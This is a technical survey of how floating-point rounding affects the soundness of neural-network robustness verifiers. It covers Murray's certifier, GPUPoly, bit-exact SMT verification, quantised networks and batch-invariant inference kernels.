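Murray tested the certifier on six classifiers running in float32. The HIGGS dataset contains particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters. The table shows the percentage of test inputs the certifier accepted. The table's last column uses extra measurements from a float64 run.

| Model | Real arithmetic | Float32, worst case | Float32, with measurements |
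|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Under the worst-case test, every model except CIFAR-10 loses at most about six percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model loses 27. The 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2, so network size doesn't explain the gap. The main difference is the size of the inputs. The allowance for rounding grows with the length of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius. The starting radius r₀ is 207 times ε for the CIFAR-10 model and 35 times ε for the 62-class EMNIST model.

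Width also matters, though less. As Murray widened the HIGGS network's layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points.

Measuring the rounding error recovers part of the loss because the worst-case formulas overestimate that error. In the toy example, every operation at (1, 0) is exact, but the certifier still allows for an error of 22u there. Before deployment, a developer can run the same network in float64 and measure how far the float32 values are from the float64 ones. That difference plus the float64 run's own worst-case error, which is tiny, bounds the float32 error at x.

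The certifier can't take this measurement at every point in the ball, but the float64 run also shows how large the numbers in each layer are at x. The certifier adds to this size the most the numbers can change within ε, and uses the total instead of r_ℓ. In the toy example, this lowers r₁ over the ball from 3 to 2. The overflow checks still use the original radii. On CIFAR-10, the measurements recover about half of the lost certificates.

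The certificate still covers other orders of addition after these measurements. The run at x only establishes a lower bound on the exact margin, and E_ball bounds the deployed network's errors throughout the ball.

The certifier rejected all of the false certificates that Murray found earlier, for every model and format. It certified nothing at the standard radii on the models that an adversary had altered. The adversary had added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. The Lipschitz constant didn't change because it doesn't depend on biases, but r_ℓ includes them. For the MNIST model, the added constant was 10⁶ in each of 128 neurons, which makes κ · r about 87 before the certifier multiplies it by the output weights.

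### Comparison with GPUPoly

Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly on the five image models. The table gives verified robust accuracy as a percentage. Murray's float32 results include the measurements.

| Model | Murray, real | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, generous float32 | GPUPoly, own float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
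| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly's own float32 mode also runs its analysis in float32, and its outward rounding accumulates until it certifies almost no inputs. To separate this effect from that of the network's rounding, Murray modified GPUPoly to run its analysis in float64 while widening each product by a float32 error. This version isn't sound, because it doesn't fully account for rounding in float32 additions, but it accepts at least as many inputs as GPUPoly's own mode. It still lost most of its real-arithmetic certificates on three models.

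Murray attributes the difference to where each tool accounts for rounding. GPUPoly widens every product in its analysis, and the extra width compounds through the layers. Murray's certifier keeps the exact analysis and subtracts one error term from the final margin. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates.

GPUPoly measures distance by the largest change to any pixel, so Murray gave it a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. This favours GPUPoly, because the box is easier to certify than the ball. The choice of models favours Murray's certifier, because they were all trained with a method designed to make Lipschitz bounds tight. GPUPoly handles convolutional and residual networks, which Murray's certifier doesn't. On the dense networks in this test, Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds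 on a graphics card.

Murray's tool certified no inputs for float16, and neither did the modified GPUPoly when Murray set it to allow for float16 errors. Murray's tool does not run if n·u is 1 or more in any layer, and the first CIFAR-10 layer has 3,072 inputs, so n·u is 1.5. For that layer, γₙ is about 3.5, so the allowed error is several times the sum of the absolute products. These results apply to networks that do all their additions in float16. Murray leaves the usual hardware arrangement, float16 products added in float32, to future work.

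### What the certificate depends on

As with the spectral-norm calculation, Rocq checks the theory but not the certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of Python, so a programming error could produce a false certificate. Murray discloses using generative AI to develop the proofs and write the program, and reports auditing the definitions and theorem statements, since a proof checker can't verify that they express what was intended. The only checks on the Python code are an audit and the comparison with the earlier verified certifier.

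The program accepts only dense ReLU networks. Murray's theory also covers other activation functions that can be computed without rounding error, and probably convolutions. It doesn't cover smooth functions such as tanh, because their implementations add their own errors.

The arithmetic must also follow the standard model, and common software may not. When Murray tested TensorFlow, it replaced subnormal float32 results with zero and had no supported way to turn this off. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour with a larger absolute error term, which has almost no effect in float32, but Murray hasn't yet checked the extension in Rocq. The experiments used a simple NumPy program instead of TensorFlow.

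Tensor cores are a bigger problem because their errors can exceed the standard model's bound. In the earlier comparison of small sums, every NVIDIA unit returned 1 for 1 + 3g/4, where g is the gap between 1 and the next float32 number. The error is 0.75g, and the bound is about 0.5g. A certificate for these units needs different constants, derived from a model of how the hardware truncates its terms.

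### Whether a practically sound verifier exists

Szász and colleagues reported in 2025 that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks. Murray describes ERAN, which includes GPUPoly, as sound for floating-point execution. These descriptions conflict only if "floating-point execution" means the same thing in both.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a poster for ERAN's GPUPoly tool, claims that GPUPoly's certificates account for rounding errors during inference as well as in the verifier. But the guarantee applies only to a particular floating-point format. According to Murray, ERAN always passes float64 data to GPUPoly, so a user who runs ERAN normally gets a certificate for a float64 network. Szász and colleagues counted such a certificate as a failure if the network violated the certified property in float32.

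Szász and colleagues also required a certificate to cover every order of addition. GPUPoly's developers claim that theirs do, but the interval from 508 to 517 is a reason to doubt it, and no ERAN configuration detected the hidden behaviour in the 512-ones network. ERAN is therefore best described as sound for a network that uses the same format and order of addition as the analysis, which is a stronger guarantee than theoretical soundness but weaker than the one Szász and colleagues required.

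Murray's certificate comes closer to their standard. Once the user specifies the number format, the γₙ bound covers every order of addition on hardware that follows the standard model. The Rocq proof covers only one fixed order, and the extension to all orders relies on a textbook result. Murray didn't test the certifier on the networks that Szász and colleagues built, which are convolutional. But its allowance for rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, so it should reject those networks because they have weights as large as 2²⁴. It would also reject a harmless network with equally large weights that cancel.

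Szász (2026) announced two verifiers from the Szeged group, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides from February. Szász claims that they handle the non-associativity of floating-point addition and are the only tools able to bound the group's environment-dependent backdoors. The slides describe the work as in preparation for publication, and they don't explain the algorithm or report how many ordinary images the tools can certify. No one can compare these tools with Murray's until a paper is available.

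### Typical errors and worst-case errors

Numerical analysts have also studied rounding in networks without trying to certify robustness, and Murray discusses two such studies from 2026. Beuzeville and colleagues prove a backward error bound, which shows that a network's computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. El Arar and colleagues bound the error in each output and use the bounds to decide which sums need higher precision. Both analyses apply to one input at a time and assume that nothing overflows, so neither is a robustness certificate. However, both cover rounding in activation functions, and Murray suggests using them to extend the certifier.

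Beuzeville and colleagues also give a probabilistic analysis. In the worst case, every rounding error pushes the result in the same direction. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically grow with √n instead of n. For 1,000 terms, √n · u is about 0.015 in float16 and 0.12 in bfloat16, compared with worst-case values of 0.63 and 48. A bound that holds with high probability must be a few times larger than √n · u but can still be far tighter than the worst-case bound. Such bounds are useful for choosing a number format or predicting ordinary accuracy.

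Probabilistic bounds that assume independent rounding errors aren't sound against an adversary, because rounding is deterministic and someone who knows the rules can choose numbers whose errors all have the same sign. When a program adds 512 ones to 2²⁴ one at a time, each addition loses exactly 1, so the total error is 512. If the errors were independent, the total would be about √512, or 23. A robustness certificate also has to hold for every input in the region, so a small chance of failure per input is not good enough. Müller and colleagues point out that changing each of an image's 3,072 values by at most one pixel level already gives 3³⁰⁷² possible images.

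## Can a verifier reason about the exact bits the network computes?

Bit-exact verification treats rounding as part of the program's definition and reasons about the specific number that each operation returns. It therefore doesn't need an error bound that covers every result rounding might produce, which in float16 can be so wide that the verifier certifies nothing. Because it models rounding exactly, bit-exact verification is in principle both sound and complete for the deployed network, although each proof covers only one program with one order of operations.

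### From a network to a formula

Usually, the user writes the network as a C program, which fixes the number format and the order of every sum, and adds a precondition on the inputs and an assertion about the output. A software verifier, a tool that checks ordinary programs for bugs, then looks for inputs that satisfy the precondition but violate the assertion. Many such tools unroll the program's loops, turn each operation into a formula over bits, and pass the combined formula to an SMT solver. If it has no solution, the assertion holds for every input that satisfies the precondition.

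Manino, Farias and colleagues give a one-line example of what this can reveal in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The SoftSign activation function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it sometimes does. At x = 15 the function returns 15/16, which is exactly 0.9375. At x = 15 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰, three float32 numbers higher, the calculation goes as follows:

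1. The denominator should be 16 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰. Just above 16, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻¹⁹ apart, so this value lies halfway between two of them. The tie rule rounds it up to 16 + 4 × 2⁻²⁰.
2. The denominator has now grown by a larger proportion than the numerator. The quotient falls slightly below 0.9375, and the division rounds it to 0.9375 − 2⁻²⁴.

A real-arithmetic verifier would correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, while a bit-exact one can find this pair of inputs.

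### One addition as a logical formula

A real-arithmetic verifier can represent the sum t = x₁ + x₂ with a single linear equation. A bit-exact formula for float32 has to describe everything an adder does:

1. Split each number into a sign, an exponent and a 24-bit significand.
2. Compare the exponents and put the larger number first.
3. Shift the smaller number's significand to the right until the digits line up. Keep two extra bits, and a third that records whether any 1 fell off the end.
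4. Add or subtract the significands.
5. Find the leading 1 of the result, shift it back into place and adjust the exponent.
6. Use the extra bits to decide whether to round up. Rounding up can cause a carry and another shift.
7. Treat zeros, subnormals, infinities and invalid results separately.

For 2²⁴ + 1, step 3 shifts the 1 by 24 places, just past the last bit of the significand. This creates an exact tie in rounding, and because the last bit is zero, step 6 drops the 1 and returns 2²⁴.

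The shift distance isn't known in advance, so the formula has to allow for every possible distance. A shifter for 27 bits needs five stages, which either move the bits by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places respectively or leave them unmoved. Each stage needs one choice per bit, for a total of 135, and steps 3 and 5 each need a shifter. Multiplying two 24-bit significands takes another 576 one-bit products. A fully connected network with 170,000 parameters performs nearly that many multiplications, so its formula starts with almost 100 million one-bit products. The solver can simplify many of them because the weights are known, but the formula remains enormous.

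The formula also lacks the structure that makes other verifiers fast. Bound propagation and linear programming rely on an exact sum being a linear function of its inputs. At the level of bits, the lowest digit can determine whether a sum is rounded up or down, and every later addition depends on the result.

### Eight software verifiers on network code

Researchers applied software verifiers to neural networks for several years before anyone compared the tools systematically. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) is part of the work that produced QNNVerifier, a tool for networks with limited-precision arithmetic. Manino and colleagues cite a discouraging early study in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix-multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

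Their own benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, of which 450 satisfy their assertion and 462 violate it. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with about 170,000 parameters. The researchers established the right answer independently for most programs. For example, they tested the mathematical and activation functions on every possible float32 input, and built some networks so that the answer followed from the design. Another 331 programs came from the network verification competition. When the researchers ran the C code, 206 of the 208 competition problems with a known counterexample still failed.

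They gave eight tools 15 minutes of processor time for each program, using the versions from the 2024 software verification competition:

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

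The average tool answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. PeSCo's ten wrong answers were false proofs. The other 215 wrong answers were false alarms, which a user can catch if the tool supplies the input that supposedly causes the failure. False alarms also make the correct answers harder to interpret, because half of the programs are unsafe and a tool that reports "unsafe" too readily will often be right by luck. Among the tools with no wrong answers, ESBMC answered the most problems correctly. All the researchers have worked on ESBMC, but they ran the unmodified public competition version.

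The largest network in the benchmark has 170,000 parameters, but the tools solved no problems near that size. On average, they solved 42% of the problems on single layers with 2 to 10 inputs and less than 10% in every category of complete networks. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 reinforcement-learning problems, and no tool solved any of the 35 problems on networks that estimate probability densities. In the category that contains the largest network, ESBMC solved 16 of 96 problems, all on networks with at most about 700 parameters.

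### Functions that the standards leave open

Some programs don't have a single bit-exact meaning, because IEEE 754 only recommends that languages provide functions such as the exponential, and the C99 standard lets each implementation decide how accurate its math library is. The exact bits of a tanh activation therefore depend on which library computes it.

In NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 180 programs call such functions. CBMC usually assumed that a call could return any number, sometimes limited to a plausible range such as −1 to 1 for a cosine. This assumption allows results that no actual library would return, and it appears to have caused most of CBMC's false alarms.

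Manino and colleagues then added the source code of two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, to the programs. MUSL is meant to keep errors small, while CORE-MATH rounds correctly and uses formally verified algorithms. With MUSL, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct ones. Other tools performed worse with the extra code. PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27, ESBMC solved 15 fewer problems and raised three false alarms, and UAutomizer returned no verdicts.

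### Progress up to 2026

To measure progress, the researchers also ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the benchmark. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers, including 210 false proofs of safety. The researchers traced a surge in false proofs in 2022 and 2023 to a mistake in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the first version of the benchmark came out.

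| ESBMC version | Correct | False proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark became part of the software competition's official problem set in 2026, and some other tools have since improved. But bit-exact verification still works only for very small floating-point networks. The false proofs show that a tool can model every bit and still be unsound because of a programming error.

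### Networks that compute with integers

Many devices avoid floating point by quantising the network, which means replacing its numbers with integers of a few bits. In a fixed-point scheme with F fractional bits, an integer ā stands for the number 2^(−F) · ā. With F = 4, for example, the integer 12 stands for 0.75. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, define each neuron, apart from an upper limit on its output, by

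x̄ᵢ = ReLU(b̄ᵢ + trunc(2^(−F) · Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ x̄ⱼ)),

where trunc drops the fractional part. The sum contains only integers, so it is exact if the register is wide enough. The neuron loses precision only once, when it truncates the finished sum.

The product of two B-bit integers needs up to 2B bits, and summing k products needs about log₂ k more. For 8-bit numbers and 1,024 products, that makes 26 bits, which fits in a 32-bit register, so the addition is exact. Exact addition is associative, so batch size and thread scheduling can't change the sum by reordering the additions.

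This no longer holds if the hardware saturates, replacing any result that is too large with the largest value the register can hold. In an 8-bit register with a maximum of 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. Some hardware instead wraps around to negative numbers, which keeps addition associative but gives a wrong answer if the final sum doesn't fit.

The associativity of integer addition also helps the verifier. The standard formula adds a neuron's products one at a time, as the network normally does. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split each sum in half repeatedly, which gives the same integer but a formula that their solver, Boolector, could handle much faster. On a digit classifier with 890 neurons, this cut the median time to check one image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes with 6-bit numbers. From 7 bits upward, the standard formula exceeded the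 16-hour limit, while the split version took 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and nearly 9 hours at 10 bits. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits. A verifier couldn't rearrange a floating-point sum this way, because the result could change.

### Robustness and the number of bits

One might hope to verify the most precise version of a network and assume that the conclusion holds for coarser ones, or the reverse. Giacobbe and colleagues show that neither works. Their example takes the input 3/2, halves it, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 3/2, truncating after each step:

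| Step | 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The values in the 3-bit column are exact. The output is below the exact value with 2 bits and above it with 1. The researchers add a second output to the network so that, for inputs near 3/2, an adversarial example exists with 2 fractional bits but not with 1 or 3.

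They also compared real-arithmetic verdicts with bit-exact ones on 244 images of digits. The table shows how often the two disagreed:

| Total bits | Only the real-arithmetic network was robust | Only the quantised network was robust |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 6-bit failures were simple misclassifications, because that network labelled only 73.4% of the images correctly. Ordinary testing would have caught these, but it would be less likely to catch the images that were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10.

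Accuracy can also stay steady while another property gets worse. For a network that predicts students' mathematics scores, the researchers calculated the largest possible gap between the predicted scores of two students who differ only in gender. This gap rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1% and 4.6%.

### Making integer verification faster

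Henzinger and colleagues proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that bit-exact verification can be harder than the real-arithmetic problem. For ReLU networks over the real numbers, the problem is in NP, meaning that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly. For quantised networks with specifications about individual bits, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes.

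The result describes the worst case and gives little information about a typical 8-bit classifier. If the number of bits is fixed and small, running the network quickly checks a counterexample, so the hardness presumably comes from problems that specify very long numbers in a compact form. The same researchers made SMT-based verification up to 1,000 times faster than earlier methods.

Others replaced the bit-level formula with methods from real-arithmetic verification. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) encoded networks quantised with PyTorch as integer linear programs. The method is sound and complete in theory, and they sped it up with bound propagation and a gradient-based search for counterexamples. A practical tool would still have to guard against the solver tolerances that produced false proofs in MIPVerify. Lechner, Žikelić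 and colleagues (2022) adapted interval bound propagation to quantised arithmetic and used it in training to make the resulting network easier to certify.

A verifier can also combine a real-arithmetic proof with an error bound. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising route to practical soundness, citing work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) on quantisation with a bounded rounding error. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so each truncation changes a number by less than the gap between neighbouring values, however large the number is.

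The simplest quantised networks are binarised ones, in which every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. If m of a neuron's n products of weight and input are +1, their sum is 2m − n, so the sum reaches a given threshold exactly when m is large enough. For five inputs, the sum is positive exactly when at least three products are +1. A satisfiability solver can handle such counting conditions without arithmetic on fractions. Jia and Rinard presented a verifier for these networks in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), and their later paper on floating-point attacks describes verification of binarised networks as sound and complete.

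### Floating-point values on a grid

In that later paper, Jia and Rinard also suggest a way to get the same certainty on floating-point hardware. Suppose every activation is a multiple of a step s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Each product is then a multiple of s₀s₁, and so is the exact sum. If the hardware's error is never larger than E, and

**s₀s₁ > 2E,**

the exact sum is the multiple of s₀s₁ nearest to the computed one. Rounding to that multiple removes the error completely. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, for example, the products are multiples of 1/256. If the exact sum is 0.25 and the hardware returns 0.2502, the nearest multiple is 64/256, which is 0.25. The bound E can be very loose, and the implementation can add the products in any order or even use the Winograd algorithm.

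Float32 summation is exact if s₀s₁ is a power of two and the absolute values of the products add up to at most 2²⁴ steps of s₀s₁, because float32 can then represent every partial sum. With s₀ = 2⁻⁸, s₁ = 2⁻⁶ and all values between −1 and 1, this covers any sum of up to 1,024 products. According to the published models of NVIDIA's tensor cores, they should also be exact under this condition, because they would have no bits to cut off.

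Jia and Rinard proposed the method without testing it. The network has to round its activations to multiples of s₀ after each layer, which may lower its accuracy. Rounding also turns each ReLU into a staircase function. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, point out that an 8-bit ReLU has 2⁸ linear pieces, whereas an ordinary one has two. An exact mixed-integer encoding needs ten binary variables for each such neuron instead of one. The method also requires a proof of the bound E for the specific hardware and software used.

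### What "quantised" can leave out

A network can have 4-bit weights and still depend on floating-point rounding. Some schemes quantise only the weights, so every sum contains floating-point activations. In the scheme that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen study, the weights and activations are integers, but the program uses floating point to add the products, rescale the sum and add the bias.

In their example network, 4-bit quantization changes the predicted class. The 4-bit version uses a step of 1/15 for both weights and activations. One neuron, whose output is the score of class A, has a weight of 0.9, stored as 14, and a bias of −0.63. Class B has a score of 0.01. For an input of 0.7, the original network computes 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.63 = 0 and chooses B. The 4-bit version converts the input to 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, which it rounds up to 11. It then computes 11 × 14 / 225 − 0.63, or about 0.054, rounds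 that to 1/15, and chooses A.

Even two programs that load the same 4-bit weights can produce different classes if they convert the input differently. In float32, multiplying 0.7 by 15 gives exactly 10.5, which rounds to 11. Dividing 0.7 by the stored value of 1/15 gives about 10.499999, which rounds to 10. With 10, the neuron's sum is negative, its output is zero, and the network classifies the input as B.

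Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen want to detect every disagreement between a quantised network and the original. For each class c, their system, CoMPAQt, computes a bound d_c on the margin by which the quantised network can choose c when the original would choose another class. If the quantised network chooses c by more than d_c, the two must agree. Otherwise the system runs a version with more bits and, if necessary, the original network. They report that the system matched the original's classification for every input and reduced computation by a factor of 3.8 on average.

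However, they define the "floating-point network" as one whose weights, biases and activations are real numbers, and they encode it as MIPVerify does. The guarantee therefore relates two mathematical models and doesn't cover the rounding that occurs when either network runs. To get an answer that doesn't depend on the order of addition, a developer has to check that the sums, the rescaling and the biases use integers too, or prove that the floating-point steps are exact.

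## Can the deployed computation be fixed so that it matches the proof?

A developer can specify the arithmetic first and make the program follow it, rather than taking the deployed arithmetic as given and describing it with error bounds or a bit-exact model. Szász and colleagues think that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the arithmetic, because covering every possible environment is too demanding. They note that if the network always adds its numbers in one known order, bound propagation is practically sound as long as it uses the same order, precision and rounding rule.

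The sum of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ shows how this helps. Suppose the network adds 2²⁴ first, then the ones, then −2²⁴, which gives 0 in float32. A verifier that adds intervals in the same order gets [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] after the first 1. Each further 1 leaves the lower bound unchanged and raises the upper bound by 2, so the final interval is [0, 1024]. This contains both the network's 0 and the exact answer, 512.

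For plain intervals, it is enough for the verifier to copy the network's order of operations. Methods such as DeepPoly must also allow for the rounding in each layer, because they combine the weights of several layers into one linear expression that the network never evaluates. Both kinds of method need a deployment with a single known order, which ordinary GPU libraries don't guarantee.

### Batch-invariant inference

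Developers of language models have already built software that fixes the order of addition, although their goal was reproducible answers, not proofs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, examines why a language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same question even when it always picks the most probable next token.

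Thinking Machines Lab found that the operations a language model uses to produce text rarely depend on which GPU thread finishes first, so the unpredictable thread order that many engineers blamed doesn't fit as an explanation. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got identical bits every time, but changing the batch size changed the result. They multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplied the first row alone, and one entry of that row differed by about 1,669. The absolute values of the products in each sum added up to about 2 × 10⁹, so the difference was only about 14 unit roundoffs of that total. The any-order bound for 4,096 products allows each result an error of about 4,096 unit roundoffs.

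A server groups requests that arrive together, so the batch size, and therefore one user's answer, depends on how many other people are using the server. To measure the effect, the researchers sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

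A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each input in an order that doesn't depend on how many other inputs the program is processing. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to do this is to use the same kernel configuration for every batch size. In tests, this approach ran at about 80% of the speed of NVIDIA's library.

Attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder. Its sums can be very long, so a kernel often splits each one into pieces and spreads them over the GPU's cores. In an ordinary kernel, the number of pieces depends on the amount of work available. The kernel might split 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 another, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, whatever else is running. If the size is 256, for example, 1,000 terms always split into three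 pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

Two widely used programs for serving language models, SGLang and vLLM, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The average slowdown was 34.35% with two of the three attention implementations that the deterministic mode supports, so LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At launch, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which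 activate only part of the network for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025) reports basic support, with work still to do on particular models and GPUs.

A classifier would benefit in the same way, since its layers also consist mostly of matrix products. One of the networks that Szász and colleagues altered failed when it processed images one at a time but not in batches of ten. Batch-invariant kernels would make it behave the same way at both batch sizes, but it might then fail at both.

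### A repeatable result can still be wrong

A program is deterministic from run to run if the same inputs, processed in the same batches, always give the same bits. It is also batch-invariant if the bits for each input stay the same whatever the batch size. Neither property guarantees that the bits match those assumed in the proof.

For the neuron with 512 ones, a batch-invariant kernel that always adds 2²⁴ first returns 0 on every run and at every batch size. If the verifier assumed that the ones come first, it proved a result of 512, and its certificate is false on every run. Conversely, a program that adds in a different order on each run still satisfies its certificate if the proof covers all those orders.

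A developer therefore has to write down the fixed order and give it to the verifier. An upgrade can also change the order. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another GPU or another version of PyTorch may return different values, even if each one gives the same results on every run. The LMSYS tests don't show whether two attention implementations agree, because they counted distinct outputs separately for each one.

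### Sums that come out the same in any order

Alternatively, a programmer can use a summation method whose result doesn't depend on the order of the additions. James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen developed such algorithms for parallel computers, where the number of processors can change the order. The main idea is to cut every number at the same binary place before adding, so that none of the additions needs rounding.

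The sum of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ has 514 terms, and none is larger than 2²⁴ in absolute value. A simplified version of the method, in float32, goes as follows:

1. Round every term to a multiple of 1,024. The two large terms don't change, and each 1 becomes 0.
2. Add the rounded terms. Even if all 514 were as large as 2²⁴, the total would be fewer than 2²⁴ steps of 1,024, so float32 can hold every partial sum exactly. The result is 0 in any order.
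3. Collect the remainders, which are the 512 ones, and repeat the process with a much smaller step, here 2⁻¹⁴. The result is 512 in any order.
4. Add the results of the two rounds, which gives 512.

The program performs several operations per number instead of one, and it requires a bound on the size of the terms before it can set the step. The result is generally inexact, because the program drops whatever remains after a fixed number of rounds. A verifier still has to allow for the dropped part, but it no longer has to account for the order of addition. The grid method that Jia and Rinard suggested for networks uses the same principle, but avoids the extra rounds by restricting the weights and activations in advance, which may reduce accuracy.

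### Generated code and network compilers

For a small network, the most direct way to control the order of operations is to avoid the big libraries. ACETONE, a research tool for safety-critical systems such as aircraft, turns a trained network into plain, sequential C code. Its main purpose is predictable timing, because engineers must be able to bound how long such a program can take. But the C source also fixes the type of every number and the grouping of every sum, and a compiler such as CompCert keeps both in the machine code.

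This makes the strategy at the start of this section practical. Software verifiers that analyse exact bits can't handle most complete networks, but a bound-propagation tool could take the order of addition from the generated code and follow it. However, ordinary C code on one processor core runs far more slowly than optimised kernels on a GPU.

Functions such as tanh need more care, because C leaves their exact results to the math library. A developer can specify which library to use, but the choice is limited. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the correctly rounded library CORE-MATH has no square root function, and its sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers don't support. Dense ReLU networks avoid this problem because they need only multiplication, addition and comparison.

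Larger networks usually go through a compiler that rearranges them for speed. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of merging a convolution with the batch normalisation after it, which rescales the convolution's output. In exact arithmetic, multiplying by a weight and then by a scale factor gives the same result as multiplying once by their product. With rounding, it may not. Suppose a computer keeps two decimal digits, the input is 1.7, the weight is 1.2 and the scale factor is 1.9:

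- Separate layers: 1.2 × 1.7 = 2.04, which rounds to 2.0, and 2.0 × 1.9 = 3.8.
- Merged layers: 1.2 × 1.9 = 2.28, which rounds to 2.3, and 2.3 × 1.7 = 3.91, which rounds to 3.9.

Researchers have two standard ways to rule out compiler mistakes. They can prove once that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program, as they did for CompCert, or use a separate tool to check each compiled program against its source. Both depend on how "meaning" is defined. If it means the function on real numbers, a correct checker will accept the merged layers above even though merging changes the floating-point output. If it means the exact floating-point result, the checker will reject the merger, along with most of the changes that make networks fast. A developer who wants the speed can verify the merged network instead of the original, but the proof applies only if nothing rearranges the network afterwards.

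### What the exchange formats leave open

Verifiers usually receive a network as an ONNX file. A developer trains the network and converts it to ONNX, the verifier proves a property of the converted version, and most publications then assume that the property holds for the original. Cordeiro and colleagues call the possible mismatch between the two versions the "implementation gap". They describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified, and nothing translates the verified file back into the developer's original program.

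Running the ONNX file itself avoids that step but doesn't fix how the arithmetic is done. The ONNX documentation is the official specification of the format's semantics, but it is written in ordinary prose and refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of some operators. The format doesn't record an order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues add that PyTorch and Keras let a user fix which algorithm performs an operation, but the ONNX runtime did not when they wrote.

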